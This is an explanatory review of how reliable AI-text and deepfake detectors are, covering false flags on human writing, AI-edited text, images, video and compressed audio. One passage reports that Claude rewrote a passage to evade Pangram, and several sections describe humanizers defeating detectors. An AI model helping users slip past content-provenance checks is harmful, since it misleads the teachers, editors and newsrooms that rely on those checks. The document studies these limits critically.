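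The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. After adjusting for length, perplexity and other features, Chambers and Kelley found that the odds of a flag were 25% higher for posts from the autism forums. Those posts tended to be shorter, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test with 33,216 posts cut to 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, and the adjusted odds were 50% higher for the autism forums.

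This is about five extra false flags per 1,000 posts, too few to detect without a very large sample. Chambers and Kelley suspect that the true difference is larger, because some people on the autism forums aren't autistic and some on the general forums are. Mixing the groups would shrink a real difference. But the forums also discuss different subjects, and a detector that reacted to the subject could produce a difference even if autistic and non-autistic people wrote alike.

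Predictability doesn't explain the result, since perplexity was about the same in both groups or slightly higher on the autism forums. OpenAI's detector is old, which limits how far the result applies to current products, but it may still be in use under other names. When Chambers and Kelley briefly tried a free detection website, it returned the same scores as OpenAI's model to two decimal places.

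The low rates are puzzling because OpenAI's old detector flagged 95% of human passages at a threshold of 0.5 in Jabarian and Imas's test, and 93% of the unedited documents from before ChatGPT in Park and colleagues' study. Reddit posts are very different from novels and manuscripts, and the studies may have used different versions of the detector. But the gap between 2% and 95% is so wide that one of the teams may have set up the detector differently or misread its output.

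### Can a published book look like AI text?

A likelihood method may also flag published writers' work because the language model has already seen the text in training, which is why it flags the US Constitution. Hans and colleagues point out that someone looking for plagiarism might want such text flagged, since it is not original.

In late 2022, the science blogger Janelle Shane tested excerpts from *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, her 2019 book about AI. One detector wrongly labeled a passage as machine-written with 98.7% confidence, NPR reports. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that text from a language model's training data tends to be unusually predictable to that model, which could explain the result. This explanation is reasonable, but nobody has shown that the detector's model was trained on the book. Comparing the published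 passages with unpublished ones that Shane wrote at the same time would be a better test of it.

A predictable style can also be mistaken for memorisation. Al Ali and colleagues found that human-written Czech Wikipedia articles were much more predictable than a general collection of printed texts, with an entropy of 2.4 compared with 3.3. They suggest this is because the language model had seen Wikipedia in training. But abstracts of Czech university theses, which a model is less likely to have memorised, had an entropy of 2.3. Encyclopedia articles and abstracts both follow set patterns, which may be enough to make them predictable.

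Memorisation also can't explain false flags on new work. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter, wrote a sample for a prospective client, who told her that several detectors had flagged it as AI. No language model could have trained on the unpublished sample. The client chose another writer and told NPR that the flags weren't the deciding factor, but McGraw believes she lost the job because of them. Callison-Burch says that stylistic patterns such as frequent em dashes and ideas in groups of three can cause such flags. McGraw now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas on purpose.

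The training-data explanation fits trained classifiers less well than likelihood methods. If a classifier's training examples include a famous novel, the novel is labeled "human", which should make a false flag less likely. Classifiers usually start out as language models already trained on large amounts of text, so familiarity with a text could still affect their results, but none of these studies demonstrates this.

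By contrast, Brinsa (2026), in *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick*, reports that a consulting project ran the whole novel through Pangram, a trained classifier, which classified 44% of it as AI-generated. The team had to divide the book into blocks and combine the results. Brinsa acknowledges that the figure depends on how they did this, but doesn't give the size of the blocks or the version of Pangram. The result also conflicts with much larger tests. Pangram flagged none of the 1,000 excerpts from novels in Jabarian and Imas's test at a threshold of 0.5, and only four of the 8,029 segments in the test with scanned romance novels.

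If Brinsa's figure is right, memorisation is still an unlikely cause. Brinsa also gave Pangram a new, unpublished passage about something that doesn't exist, and Pangram scored it as 100% AI. The passage was written without AI, apart from Grammarly's help with typos and punctuation. Claude then rewrote it to evade the detector, and the score fell to 74%.

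## What do detectors do with text that a person and a model wrote together?

Whether Pangram was wrong about Brinsa's unpublished passage depends on whether Grammarly's corrections turn a person's writing into AI writing. A test with two classes, human and AI, needs a true label for every text, and a text written by both has none until someone decides how much help from a model makes it AI writing.

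Texts that a person and a model wrote together are common. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the messages about writing asked the chatbot to change the user's own text.

Thai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mixed text. In "heterogeneous" text, each passage has one author, as when a person writes the first paragraph of a restaurant review and ChatGPT writes the next. Every word therefore has a correct label, and a detector that scores a document in pieces can look for the point where the author changes. The hybrid papers in the Educational Integrity study were heterogeneous, and Pangram's average estimate was within about a percentage point of the true share of AI text. In "homogeneous" text, a person writes the whole review and ChatGPT rephrases it. The result expresses the person's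 opinions mostly in the model's words, so no sentence is wholly the work of either.

*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) concludes that no generally applicable method can reliably identify mixed essays. It makes a partial exception for exams with fixed questions, where examiners can generate a pool of AI essays for each question, perhaps 200, and look for substantial overlap with a candidate's essay. An overlap gives them a matching text to examine, which a detector's score does not.

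### The Notre Dame study

Karr and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame tested Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on 642 English research abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–2015 and 336 from 2023–2025. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, produced three new versions of each abstract. It rewrote the original without seeing the article, rewrote the original with the full article as background, and wrote a new abstract from the article alone. The researchers ran every version through both detectors and counted a text as flagged if it scored at least 0.50.

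| Share flagged | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Rewritten from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Rewritten with the article as background | 80.1% | 45.4% | 82.1% | 51.2% |
| Newly written from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| All three AI versions after a humanizer | 1.5% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 3.9% |

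In the second row, Pangram flagged 64.4% of the older abstracts that Gemini rewrote. That means it missed 35.6% if rewritten abstracts count as AI text, or wrongly flagged 64.4% if they count as the author's own work with some help.

The flags on recent originals aren't proven errors either, because nobody knows which authors used AI. Pangram flagged 50 of the 336 recent originals but none of the 306 older abstracts, so its false positive rate on the older ones is probably below 1%. At 1%, about three of the 50 flags would be false. This assumes that the false positive rate is the same for recent abstracts as for those written ten years ago, which may not be true. The detectors may have trained on some of the older abstracts, and researchers who read a lot of AI text may have picked up some of its habits.

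The flag rates on recent originals also differed greatly by field.

| 2023–2025 (Pangram / GPTZero) | Originals flagged | Rewrites from the abstract alone flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.1% / 1.1% | 73.7% / 46.3% |
| Computer science | 9.6% / 6.0% | 69.9% / 36.1% |
| Political science | 24.1% / 15.2% | 86.1% / 54.4% |
| Theology | 26.6% / 15.2% | 92.4% / 58.2% |

Theological prose doesn't seem to trigger flags by itself, since neither detector flagged any theology abstract from 2013–2015. Pangram was somewhat better at recognising Gemini's rewriting in theology than in chemistry, but that difference is far too small to explain the nearly thirteenfold gap between the original abstracts. Theologians may use AI for their abstracts more often or more heavily.

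Karr and colleagues point instead to vocabulary, because abstracts with more long words and more words from a standard academic list tended to get higher detector scores, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.35. But they pooled the originals with Gemini's versions, so the correlations may only show that Gemini uses more of these words than the original authors did. When the researchers averaged the versions of each paper, the correlations fell to between 0.07 and 0.15. These results are weak evidence that academic vocabulary causes false flags on human writing.

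### How light were the "light" rewrites?

Karr and colleagues treat the rewrites from the abstract alone as a stand-in for the kind of AI help that universities often allow. However, they prompted Gemini to make the abstract "sound better and more human-like" and to make at least some changes, without limiting it to grammar. They acknowledge in an appendix that the result is closer to light generative rewriting. Pangram's flag rates of 64% and 80%, and GPTZero's of 38% and 49%, therefore don't measure the risk for a student who uses a chatbot only to correct punctuation.

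The threshold also hides Pangram's separate labels for light and moderate AI assistance, which the detector has had since version 3.0, according to Pangram's *Introducing AI Assistance Detection*. Pangram might have correctly given one of those labels to some of the abstracts that Karr and colleagues counted as flagged.

Both detectors missed at least 96% of the abstracts that had been run through the humanizer, Undetectable AI. Agreement between them also fell sharply, so the few abstracts that each still flagged were mostly different.

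Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing now carries a higher risk of punishment than using a humanizer to evade detection. That follows if the writer's university permits this kind of rewriting. The researchers didn't check whether the humanized abstracts were still accurate, so it's unclear whether the humanizer produces usable work. On average, it lengthened the texts from 180 words to 229.

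### Can detectors tell a little editing from a lot?

In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) tested twelve detectors on human texts that models had edited to different degrees. They took 300 texts of six kinds, including speeches and paper abstracts, and had five models polish each one with eleven different instructions. Four instructions ranged from "extremely minor" to "major" polishing, and the other seven gave a percentage of words to change, from 1% to 75%. They removed versions whose meaning had changed too much, which left 14,713 polished texts.

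Most of the detectors wrongly flagged between 1% and 8% of the unedited texts. GLTR, an older likelihood tool, flagged 6.8% of them, but 40.9% after GPT-4o was asked for extremely minor polishing. ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the versions Llama 2 produced from the same instruction, Pangram flagged 43% and GPTZero flagged 65%.

More polishing often made little difference to the share of texts flagged. One RoBERTa detector flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of texts when a model was supposed to change 1% of the words, and 9.6% when it was supposed to change 75%. Fast-DetectGPT may barely react to polishing at all, which is a different fault from overreacting to it.

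Saha and Feizi also found that detectors flagged polishing by older and smaller models more often, which they call a bias. But a model asked for minor changes may make major ones. Each model polished 1,200 texts to a requested degree, and 1,152 of GPT-4o's remained in the final dataset, compared with 744 of Llama 2's. If most of Llama 2's missing texts were removed because they differed too much from the originals, Llama 2 was probably editing more heavily in general, and the detectors may have been right to flag its work more often.

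### Detectors that grade the amount of editing

Saha and Feizi recommend replacing the yes-or-no verdict with labels for different degrees of AI involvement. EditLens, which Thai and colleagues built at Pangram, scores a text from 0 (no AI editing) to 1 (the most AI editing).

To train it, they took human texts from before ChatGPT and had models edit them with a wide range of prompts. They then measured how far each edited version *y* was from its original *x*. One of their measures uses an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and calculates the distance

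$$\Delta(x,y) = 1 - \cos\big(e(x), e(y)\big)$$

where *e* is the embedding. The distance is 0 if the two texts are identical and grows as the edits get heavier. EditLens learns to predict this distance from the edited version alone, because a teacher who receives an essay doesn't have the original. The best possible prediction is the average distance over all the originals that could have led to the text:

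$$f^*(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(X,y) \mid Y=y\big]$$

A detector's score is an estimate based on how similar texts are usually written. If one student writes a paragraph unaided and another arrives at the same paragraph after heavy AI editing, the detector gives both the same score.

The distance is also only a rough measure of what people mean by heavy editing. Thai and colleagues had three experienced annotators choose the text with more AI editing in each of 100 pairs of edited texts. Leaving out ties, agreement among the annotators and the distance measure was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

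On Pangram's own test, EditLens sorted 90.2% of texts correctly into human, AI-edited and AI-generated, compared with 74.7% for GPTZero. Editing by a model raised the score of human text by 0.38 on average but lowered the score of AI text by only 0.05, so editing alone doesn't raise the score. Among texts edited with Grammarly, the instruction "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, while requests for a summary or more detail produced the highest. Pangram's commercial detector has used this method since version 3.0, according to *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026).

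The one large outside test of EditLens comes from *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, in which Boston University researchers ran a smaller, public version of the model on 273,420 AI-edited copies of human texts. The table groups the copies by roughly how many of the words changed.

| Words changed | Labelled human | Labelled edited | Labelled AI-generated |
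|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 58% | 42% | under 1% |
| 20–40% | 14% | 83% | 3% |
| 40–60% | 5% | 78% | 18% |
| 60–80% | 1% | 60% | 39% |
| Over 80% | 3% | 50% | 47% |

The labels follow the amount of editing quite well. When the prompt asked only for grammar corrections, EditLens labelled 1.1% of the texts AI-generated, but overall it gave that label to 27% of texts that began as human writing. The results may somewhat overstate the detector's accuracy, because the researchers took their editing prompts from Thai and colleagues and set the thresholds on labelled examples of the same kinds of text.

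The Boston researchers also found that AI editing changes text differently from AI generation, not just less. AI-generated texts had more varied vocabulary and higher entropy (here, a measure of how evenly a text uses its different words) than human texts, while editing increased variety only slightly and lowered entropy. A simple classifier using fourteen such features separated edited from generated text with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.85 for EditLens. EditLens was much better at separating edited from human text, at 0.97 against 0.80. The simple classifier had an advantage because it was trained on edits by the same three models, but the two methods clearly detect different signs.

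*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports an outside test of Pangram's commercial labels, in which Pangram labelled 4,999 of 5,000 human abstracts fully human-written. Pangram also gave that label to many abstracts that AI had rewritten, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. These miss rates also depended strongly on which model did the rewriting.

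Two tools that grade AI involvement can disagree widely. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares a detector of that name with EditLens on peer reviews of about 600 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. EditLens labelled 24% of the reviews AI-generated, 32% AI-refined and 44% human. Sem-Detect's figures were 5%, 61% and 34%, so the estimated share of AI-generated reviews differed almost fivefold between the tools. Nobody knows the true shares, so the comparison can't show which tool is more accurate.

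*MixDetect* (2026) describes a tool that scores every word for AI editing, which could help a teacher see whether AI rewrote one paragraph or made light changes throughout. Its overall scores have a correlation of over 0.9 with those of EditLens, but this agreement doesn't show that either tool is accurate, because both could share the same errors.

### Wording and ideas

Even a perfect measure of AI editing would only describe a text's wording. In August 2026, Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100% AI-generated, and he replied, "Of course I used AI." Paul Gigot, who edits the newspaper's opinion pages, defended the piece on the grounds that the argument was Druckenmiller's own. Pangram and Gigot could both be right, because a model could have put Druckenmiller's argument into words.

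Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, recount this dispute and try to detect the source of the ideas instead. Their detector, IdeaLens, has a language model reduce a document to an outline of its claims and events, then classifies the outline, which contains little of the original wording. They trained it on a million web documents that Pangram had labelled human or AI, assuming that each document's words and ideas came from the same source.

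IdeaLens and Pangram 4 were also tested on documents whose ideas and wording came from different sources. When GPT-5.6 models wrote documents from a bare topic, IdeaLens flagged 94.9%. When the prompt contained a full outline of a human-written document, IdeaLens flagged only 6.8%, while Pangram 4 flagged 92.4%. For the opposite case, 17 computer scientists wrote 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated ones. IdeaLens flagged 68% of these and Pangram 4 flagged 8%. A student who gets every idea from a chatbot but writes the essay themselves will therefore usually pass a conventional detector.

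IdeaLens can show that an outline resembles those of AI documents, but not who had an idea. It flagged the ideas in Druckenmiller's article too, but nobody can check that verdict without his notes or chat logs. It also tends to treat vague details and overstated claims as signs of AI, though people write these too. The researchers warn against using its predictions as conclusive evidence. Pangram gave them research credits, and two of them have co-written papers on its detectors, but these ties don't obviously favour IdeaLens.

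### Is a flag on edited text a false accusation?

Saha and Feizi count flags on lightly polished text as false positives because a person wrote the text and the model changed little. Such a flag can lead to an unfair accusation of plagiarism.

The opposing view is that flagging such text is correct, because a model did write some of the words. Any mistake comes later, when an institution treats the flag as proof that the student didn't do the work. Karr and colleagues, who criticise the detectors, partly agree. They write that the scores reflect traces of a model in the wording, not ownership of the ideas, and can't show how much of the effort was the author's.

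Which view is right depends largely on what the label means. If a chatbot only corrected three commas in an essay, "AI-generated" is false whatever the university's rules are, but "AI-assisted" is true, and it's an accusation only if the rules forbid such help. If a chatbot rewrote every sentence, it's correct to flag the wording even if every idea came from the student.

More detailed labels help only if people use them. When Rajendhran and colleagues reduced Pangram 4's three labels to two, the detector flagged 54.6% of human essays after a language model made minor corrections, and 94.3% after a full rewrite that kept the content. A university that checks only whether an essay was flagged would treat many students in both groups the same way. Even the right label can't show whether a student asked a chatbot to polish a finished draft or to write one from a few notes. Checking drafts and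 revision histories and asking the author to explain the work, as Karr and colleagues recommend, can help distinguish these cases.

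## How accurate are image, video and audio detectors?

A dispute like the one over polished essays arises with photos, because people use AI to brighten them or blur their backgrounds. Anyone testing image, video or audio detectors has to decide how to count such edits. Testers also face a problem that is rare with text, because websites and phone networks compress or resize most of the images and recordings they carry. This can erase the traces of a generator or leave similar traces in real material.

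### Images

*Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) is a study for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. It tested five detectors on 15 authentic images of the US-Iran war, taken from news agencies, newspapers and Google Earth. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok then made two edited copies of each image. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred unnecessary background details. The heavy edit changed the picture's meaning, for instance by adding a missile hitting a ship.

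The table shows how many of the 15 images each tool rated at least 50% likely to be AI-generated.

| | Authentic | Lightly edited | Heavily edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

(For Hive's heavy edits, Blachez and colleagues give both a count of nine and a rate of 73.33%, which would be eleven.)

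Hive and Sightengine flagged no authentic images, but they also caught the fewest heavy edits. Sightengine's founder told NewsGuard that the company's basic model is meant to detect fully generated or heavily edited images, and that it has more advanced models for lighter edits. NewsGuard used the free or cheapest version of each tool, so more expensive versions might do better.

The flags don't reliably show whether an edit changed what a picture depicts. ScamAI flagged 14 of the copies with better lighting but only 12 of the copies with false content. Its co-founder, Dennis Ng, said the tool counts any photo with an AI filter as manipulated, and by that rule the 14 flags are correct. But someone who sees the label "AI-generated" on a photo of a missile may well conclude that there was no missile. AI or Not was best at telling untouched images from edited ones, flagging 28 of the 30 edited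 copies and only one original, but its flag doesn't distinguish a brightened photo from one with a missile added.

Fifteen images are too few to give precise rates. ScamAI's actual false positive rate on such images could be from 16% to 68%, and Hive's and Sightengine's could be as high as 18%. The gap between ScamAI and those two is probably not due to chance, but the gap between ZeroGPT's three false flags and AI or Not's one could easily be. The audit included no fully AI-generated images, so it can't show how often the tools catch them.

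A February 2026 test for the New York Times involved more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots (Thompson, *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?*). Many of the tools quickly identified a simple ChatGPT picture of two people laughing as AI-generated, though ChatGPT itself did not. They had more trouble with a picture of an invented seaside port, possibly because some detectors are trained mainly on faces, for use in security and fraud checks. Overall, the tools were better at recognising real images than fake ones.

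Most of the detectors in that test missed AI alterations to real photographs, including an altered picture of an arrested woman that the White House posted. In NewsGuard's audit, three of the five tools caught at least 80% of the heavy edits. The newspaper's article doesn't give error rates for each tool, so it's hard to say whether the two results differ because of the tools or the pictures. AI or Not's chief executive told the newspaper that the company's newest model recognised the images its public model had missed. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the company already knew those images were fake.

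In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) compared many more tools on deliberately difficult images. They ran 79 fake and 21 real images through five commercial detectors, seven general-purpose AI models that accept images, and 24 free detectors. The fakes included face swaps, stills from AI video and real photos with a small AI edit. The edited photos were the hardest to detect, because a detector that scores the whole image is scoring mostly authentic pixels. These are some of the results at a threshold of 0.5.

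| | Fakes caught | Real images flagged (of 21) | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 99% | 3 | 96% | 0.98 |
| Reality Defender | 84% | 2 | 85% | 0.89 |
| TruthScan | 35% | 0 | 49% | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 0 | 49% | 0.79 |
| Hive | 30% | 0 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Sightengine | 25% | 0 | 41% | 0.70 |
| dima806, a free detector | 100% | 19 | 81% | 0.66 |

The accuracy column is almost useless here, because a program that called every image fake would score 79%. The free detector dima806 calls nearly every image fake, and its accuracy is far higher than Hive's, even though Hive is much better at ranking fake images above real ones, with an AUROC of 0.90. Hive misses 70% of the fakes because its threshold for calling an image fake is too high for this material.

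Across the tests by NewsGuard and by Deshmukh and colleagues, Hive and Sightengine each checked 36 real images and flagged none of them. Both tools also missed many of the altered or generated images. A newsroom can therefore take a flag from either tool fairly seriously, but a "not AI" result is weak evidence that an image is real.

Deshmukh and colleagues chose hard images, and they call the collection a stress test, not an estimate of accuracy in normal use. Of the 100 images, 78 are thumbnail-sized, at most 256 pixels on the longer side. They ran each model only once. Neural Defend's lead over the other commercial detectors in catching fakes is too large to be chance, but it wrongly flagged three of the 21 real images, so its true false-positive rate could be anything from 3% to 36%.

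### Video

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of detectors on fakes that people had encountered online. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording that AI has generated or altered, usually to show a person. The researchers collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. Most of this came from users of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit detection website, who had submitted material they suspected was fake.

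Free detectors did much worse on it than on the older datasets their developers had used to test them. Their AUROC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so a detector that starts near 1 and loses half can no longer separate real from fake. The best free detector in any medium reached an AUROC of 0.58.

Chandra and colleagues also tested 22 commercial models from companies including Hive, Reality Defender, Pindrop and Sensity. These did better than the free ones, but none reached 90% accuracy, roughly the level of agreement among the study's own labellers. The companies' contracts required the results to be anonymous, so a buyer can't learn which product did best. The models date from December 2024, so the results are a poor guide to current products.

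The material was probably harder than average, since people tended to upload clips they couldn't judge themselves. But the researchers removed items they couldn't label with confidence, which may have excluded some of the hardest cases. The audio results may also overstate the commercial detectors' accuracy. When a recording's source didn't show whether it was real, the researchers labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

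Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test with newer generators in *DF26*. They took 271 real clips, each showing one person speaking in a setting such as a press briefing or a studio interview, and had an AI model describe each scene. Seven video generators then produced 2,420 fakes from these descriptions and, in some cases, the clip's first frame. All the clips are silent, five seconds long and the same resolution. They also rejected real clips with captions or logos, which a detector could have used to tell real clips from fakes.

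All nine research detectors tested on DF26 were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The best, GenD-PE, had an AUROC of 0.697. The two that analyse movement between frames had AUROCs of 0.498 and 0.631, down from 0.943 and 0.923 on Celeb-DF++, a benchmark of face swaps and animated faces.

These averages hide large differences between generators. The table compares PwTF-DVD, the better of the two movement detectors, with GenD-PE and with human viewers.

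| Generator | Fakes that viewers recognised | PwTF-DVD, AUROC | GenD-PE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.5% | 0.345 | 0.665 |
| Veo 3.1 | 47.5% | 0.267 | 0.766 |
| Wan 2.2, from a description | 52.1% | 0.929 | 0.586 |
| LTX 2.3, from a first frame | 25.2% | 0.795 | 0.815 |

The detector PwTF-DVD is very good at recognising clips generated by Wan 2.2 but does worse than chance on Google's Veo 3.1. When it compares a real clip with a Veo 3.1 clip, it gives the real one the higher "fake" score 73% of the time. Testing it only on Wan 2.2 would therefore give a very misleading picture of how it performs on Veo 3.1.

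People and detectors also fail on different clips. Viewers recognised 52.6% of fakes across all the generators in DF26, but only a quarter of those from LTX 2.3. They also called 24% of real clips fake, so they did no better than guessing on LTX 2.3, while both detectors ranked most of those fakes as more suspicious than real clips. Viewers did well on Grok Imagine fakes, where PwTF-DVD did badly. A person's judgement could therefore add useful information to a detector's score. However, the viewers were mostly students at technical universities and saw only short clips without sound.

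Shykula and colleagues didn't test any commercial products, and there is little recent evidence on them. Only a few tools in the New York Times test could analyse video. These had mixed results overall but did well on real videos, such as iPhone recordings and news clips.

### Audio

Some commercial audio detectors do extremely well on clean speech. The most extensive comparison is a leaderboard by Podonos, a voice AI company. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) describes the leaderboard's release of 29 October 2026. The test set has 4,524 short English clips, half real and half made by about 25 voice generators, saved in six common file formats. Podonos keeps secret which clips are real.

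| | Real clips flagged | Fake clips missed | Clips refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Resemble DETECT-World | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Pindrop | 6.2% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Corsound AI | 1.0% | 23.1% | 14.3% |
| Hive | 2.4% | 30.5% | 0% |
| Reality Defender | 53.7% | 3.6% | 17.2% |
| NII AntiDeepfake, a free detector | 0.4% | 58.6% | 0% |

A company's results on images evidently don't predict its results on audio. Reality Defender came second of 36 in the image test by Deshmukh and colleagues, but in this audio test it flagged more than half of the real voices as fake.

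The results near the top call for some caution. Selvarajan and colleagues work for Neural Defend, which came first. Most companies now run their own detectors and send Podonos the verdicts. Since October, each company has also seen its score before deciding whether to publish it, so bad results may never appear. The real clips come from three public collections of recorded speech, which a company could have used for training. These problems don't account for the large differences between products, but a detector that is 99.93% accurate on these clips may be less accurate on a customer's phone call.

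A detector's accuracy on the leaderboard can also rise while it flags more real clips as fake. In May 2026, Aurigin AI's detector flagged 1.5% of real clips and missed 5% of fakes, according to Biometric Update's *Aurigin AI shows top-tier audio deepfake detection accuracy in new benchmark*. By October it flagged 2.4% of real clips and missed 1.1% of fakes, and its accuracy had risen from 96.75% to 98.21%.

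Free detectors did much worse. In Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, nine of them scored between 47.6% and 62.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. One labeled every clip fake, and three missed over 90% of the fakes.

The New York Times's audio results were encouraging but less detailed. Seven of the tools it tested could check audio, and the best two, Sensity and Resemble, recognised AI voices and music even after heavy alteration and correctly identified the real voices.

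Fake speech is harder to detect in phone calls. Podonos has released versions of its clips that imitate landlines and mobile networks, but the October release has no results for them. Published tests with phone-quality audio mostly use research detectors and report the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal. An EER of 0% is perfect and 50% is chance.

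In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) built a simple detector from 36 measurements of a voice and tested it on speech that had passed through telephone and other codecs, the programs that compress sound for transmission. Its equal error rate (EER) rose from 9.5% to 23.5%. A version with only four measurements, all related to the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, rose from 17.0% to 22.9%. The two detectors were almost equally bad on compressed speech, so the second one's smaller increase reflects its higher error rate before compression more than greater robustness.

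The amount of compression greatly affects how accurate audio detectors are. Heavier compression means a lower bitrate, which leaves fewer bits to describe each second of sound. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports one detector's error rates on three datasets after compression with common formats such as MP3.

| Error rate (%) | Original | 96 kbit/s | 48 kbit/s | 24 kbit/s | 12 kbit/s |
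|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| In-the-Wild | 8.3 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 25.1 |
| FoR | 11.4 | 9.6 | 14.5 | 24.5 | 35.8 |

At 96 kbit/s the compression did no harm, but at 12 kbit/s the error rate at least tripled on every dataset. A common mobile-phone codec, AMR-NB, runs at 12.2 kbit/s, so the last column is probably the most relevant to a bank that wants to screen calls. (Phone codecs are designed for speech, so the effect of a real call could be somewhat different.)

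Good commercial detectors can also be less accurate on compressed files. On another leaderboard, DFBench's *The Speech Deepfake Detection Benchmark 2025*, the top system, by Resemble AI, was 98.1% accurate on WAV files, which are normally uncompressed, and 94.7% accurate on WebM, a compressed web format. Its error rate was almost three times as high on the WebM files.

### How ordinary processing changes the verdict

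Compression and resizing save space by discarding detail that people hardly notice, and many of a generator's traces are in that detail. Suppose a generator leaves a faint checkerboard pattern in which every other pixel is slightly too bright and the ones between are slightly too dark. A website then shrinks the image from 1,024 pixels across to 256, replacing each four-by-four block of pixels with its average. Each block has eight bright pixels and eight dark ones, so the pattern cancels out. The picture looks the same, but a detector that relied on the checkerboard can no longer identify it as generated.

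JPEG compression has a similar effect. It describes each small block of an image as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, then rounds off the numbers for the fine ones, many of them to zero. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* that forgers can benefit without any special effort, because the final re-encoding of a fake often hides its most obvious flaws.

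Processing can also make real material look fake. Some synthetic voices lack energy at high frequencies, and a detector may learn to treat this as a sign that a voice is fake. But a traditional phone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, so a real voice on the phone lacks that energy too.

Several experiments on speech have found false alarms of this kind. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) separates false alarms from missed fakes by compressing only the real recordings or only the fake ones, and shows that a codec can make both real and fake speech look more fake to a detector. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026), researchers evened out the loudness of recordings by turning down the loudest parts and then turning everything up. With the threshold unchanged, the detectors' false positive rate rose to between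 8% and 12%, while the share of fakes they missed stayed about the same.

Newer codecs make the problem worse. A neural codec reduces speech to a short code, then uses a neural network to rebuild the sound. Some voice generators produce speech in the same way. In *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026), a detector had an EER of 9% on a standard benchmark and 33% on fakes made with neural codecs. When the real speech had also gone through such codecs, the EER was 45%, close to chance. Whether this rebuilt speech should be labeled real or fake is debatable, because it has a real person's words and voice but a neural network produced every sound.

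Software that cleans up a recording can also lead detectors to label genuine speech as fake. In a March 2026 study, *What Counts as Real?*, detectors often made this mistake after software had restored the speech or changed the quality of the voice, according to a summary by Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute. Removing the hiss from an old interview before publishing it may therefore make the interview more likely to be flagged as fake.

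The makers of image detectors describe similar weaknesses. When NewsGuard asked about the false alarms on war photographs, ZeroGPT's chief executive blamed resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur, and acknowledged that pictures from conflict zones often have several of these. ScamAI's co-founder said that detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real image. These explanations are plausible, but nobody tested them by running the photographers' original files through the same tools. If they are right, the tools are least reliable on compressed copies of dramatic photos from social media, which are the pictures people most often want to check.

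### A false alarm on real footage

During the war with Iran, false claims spread online that a missile strike had killed or maimed Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. He posted a video of himself drinking coffee in a café to show that he was alive. Social media users ran the video through the detector Hive, which gave it a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated, and anti-Israel and pro-Iran accounts presented the result as proof that he was dead. The video was real, and Blachez and colleagues report that it matched other pictures and videos from the same café.

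They suggest that a filter or light edit slightly blurred the background and that Hive reacted to the blur. Their audit supports this, since Hive flagged none of the untouched images but four of the 15 with improved lighting and a blurred background. Hive didn't answer their questions, though, so the explanation remains a guess. Running an unfiltered copy of the video through the same version of Hive would be a good way to check it.

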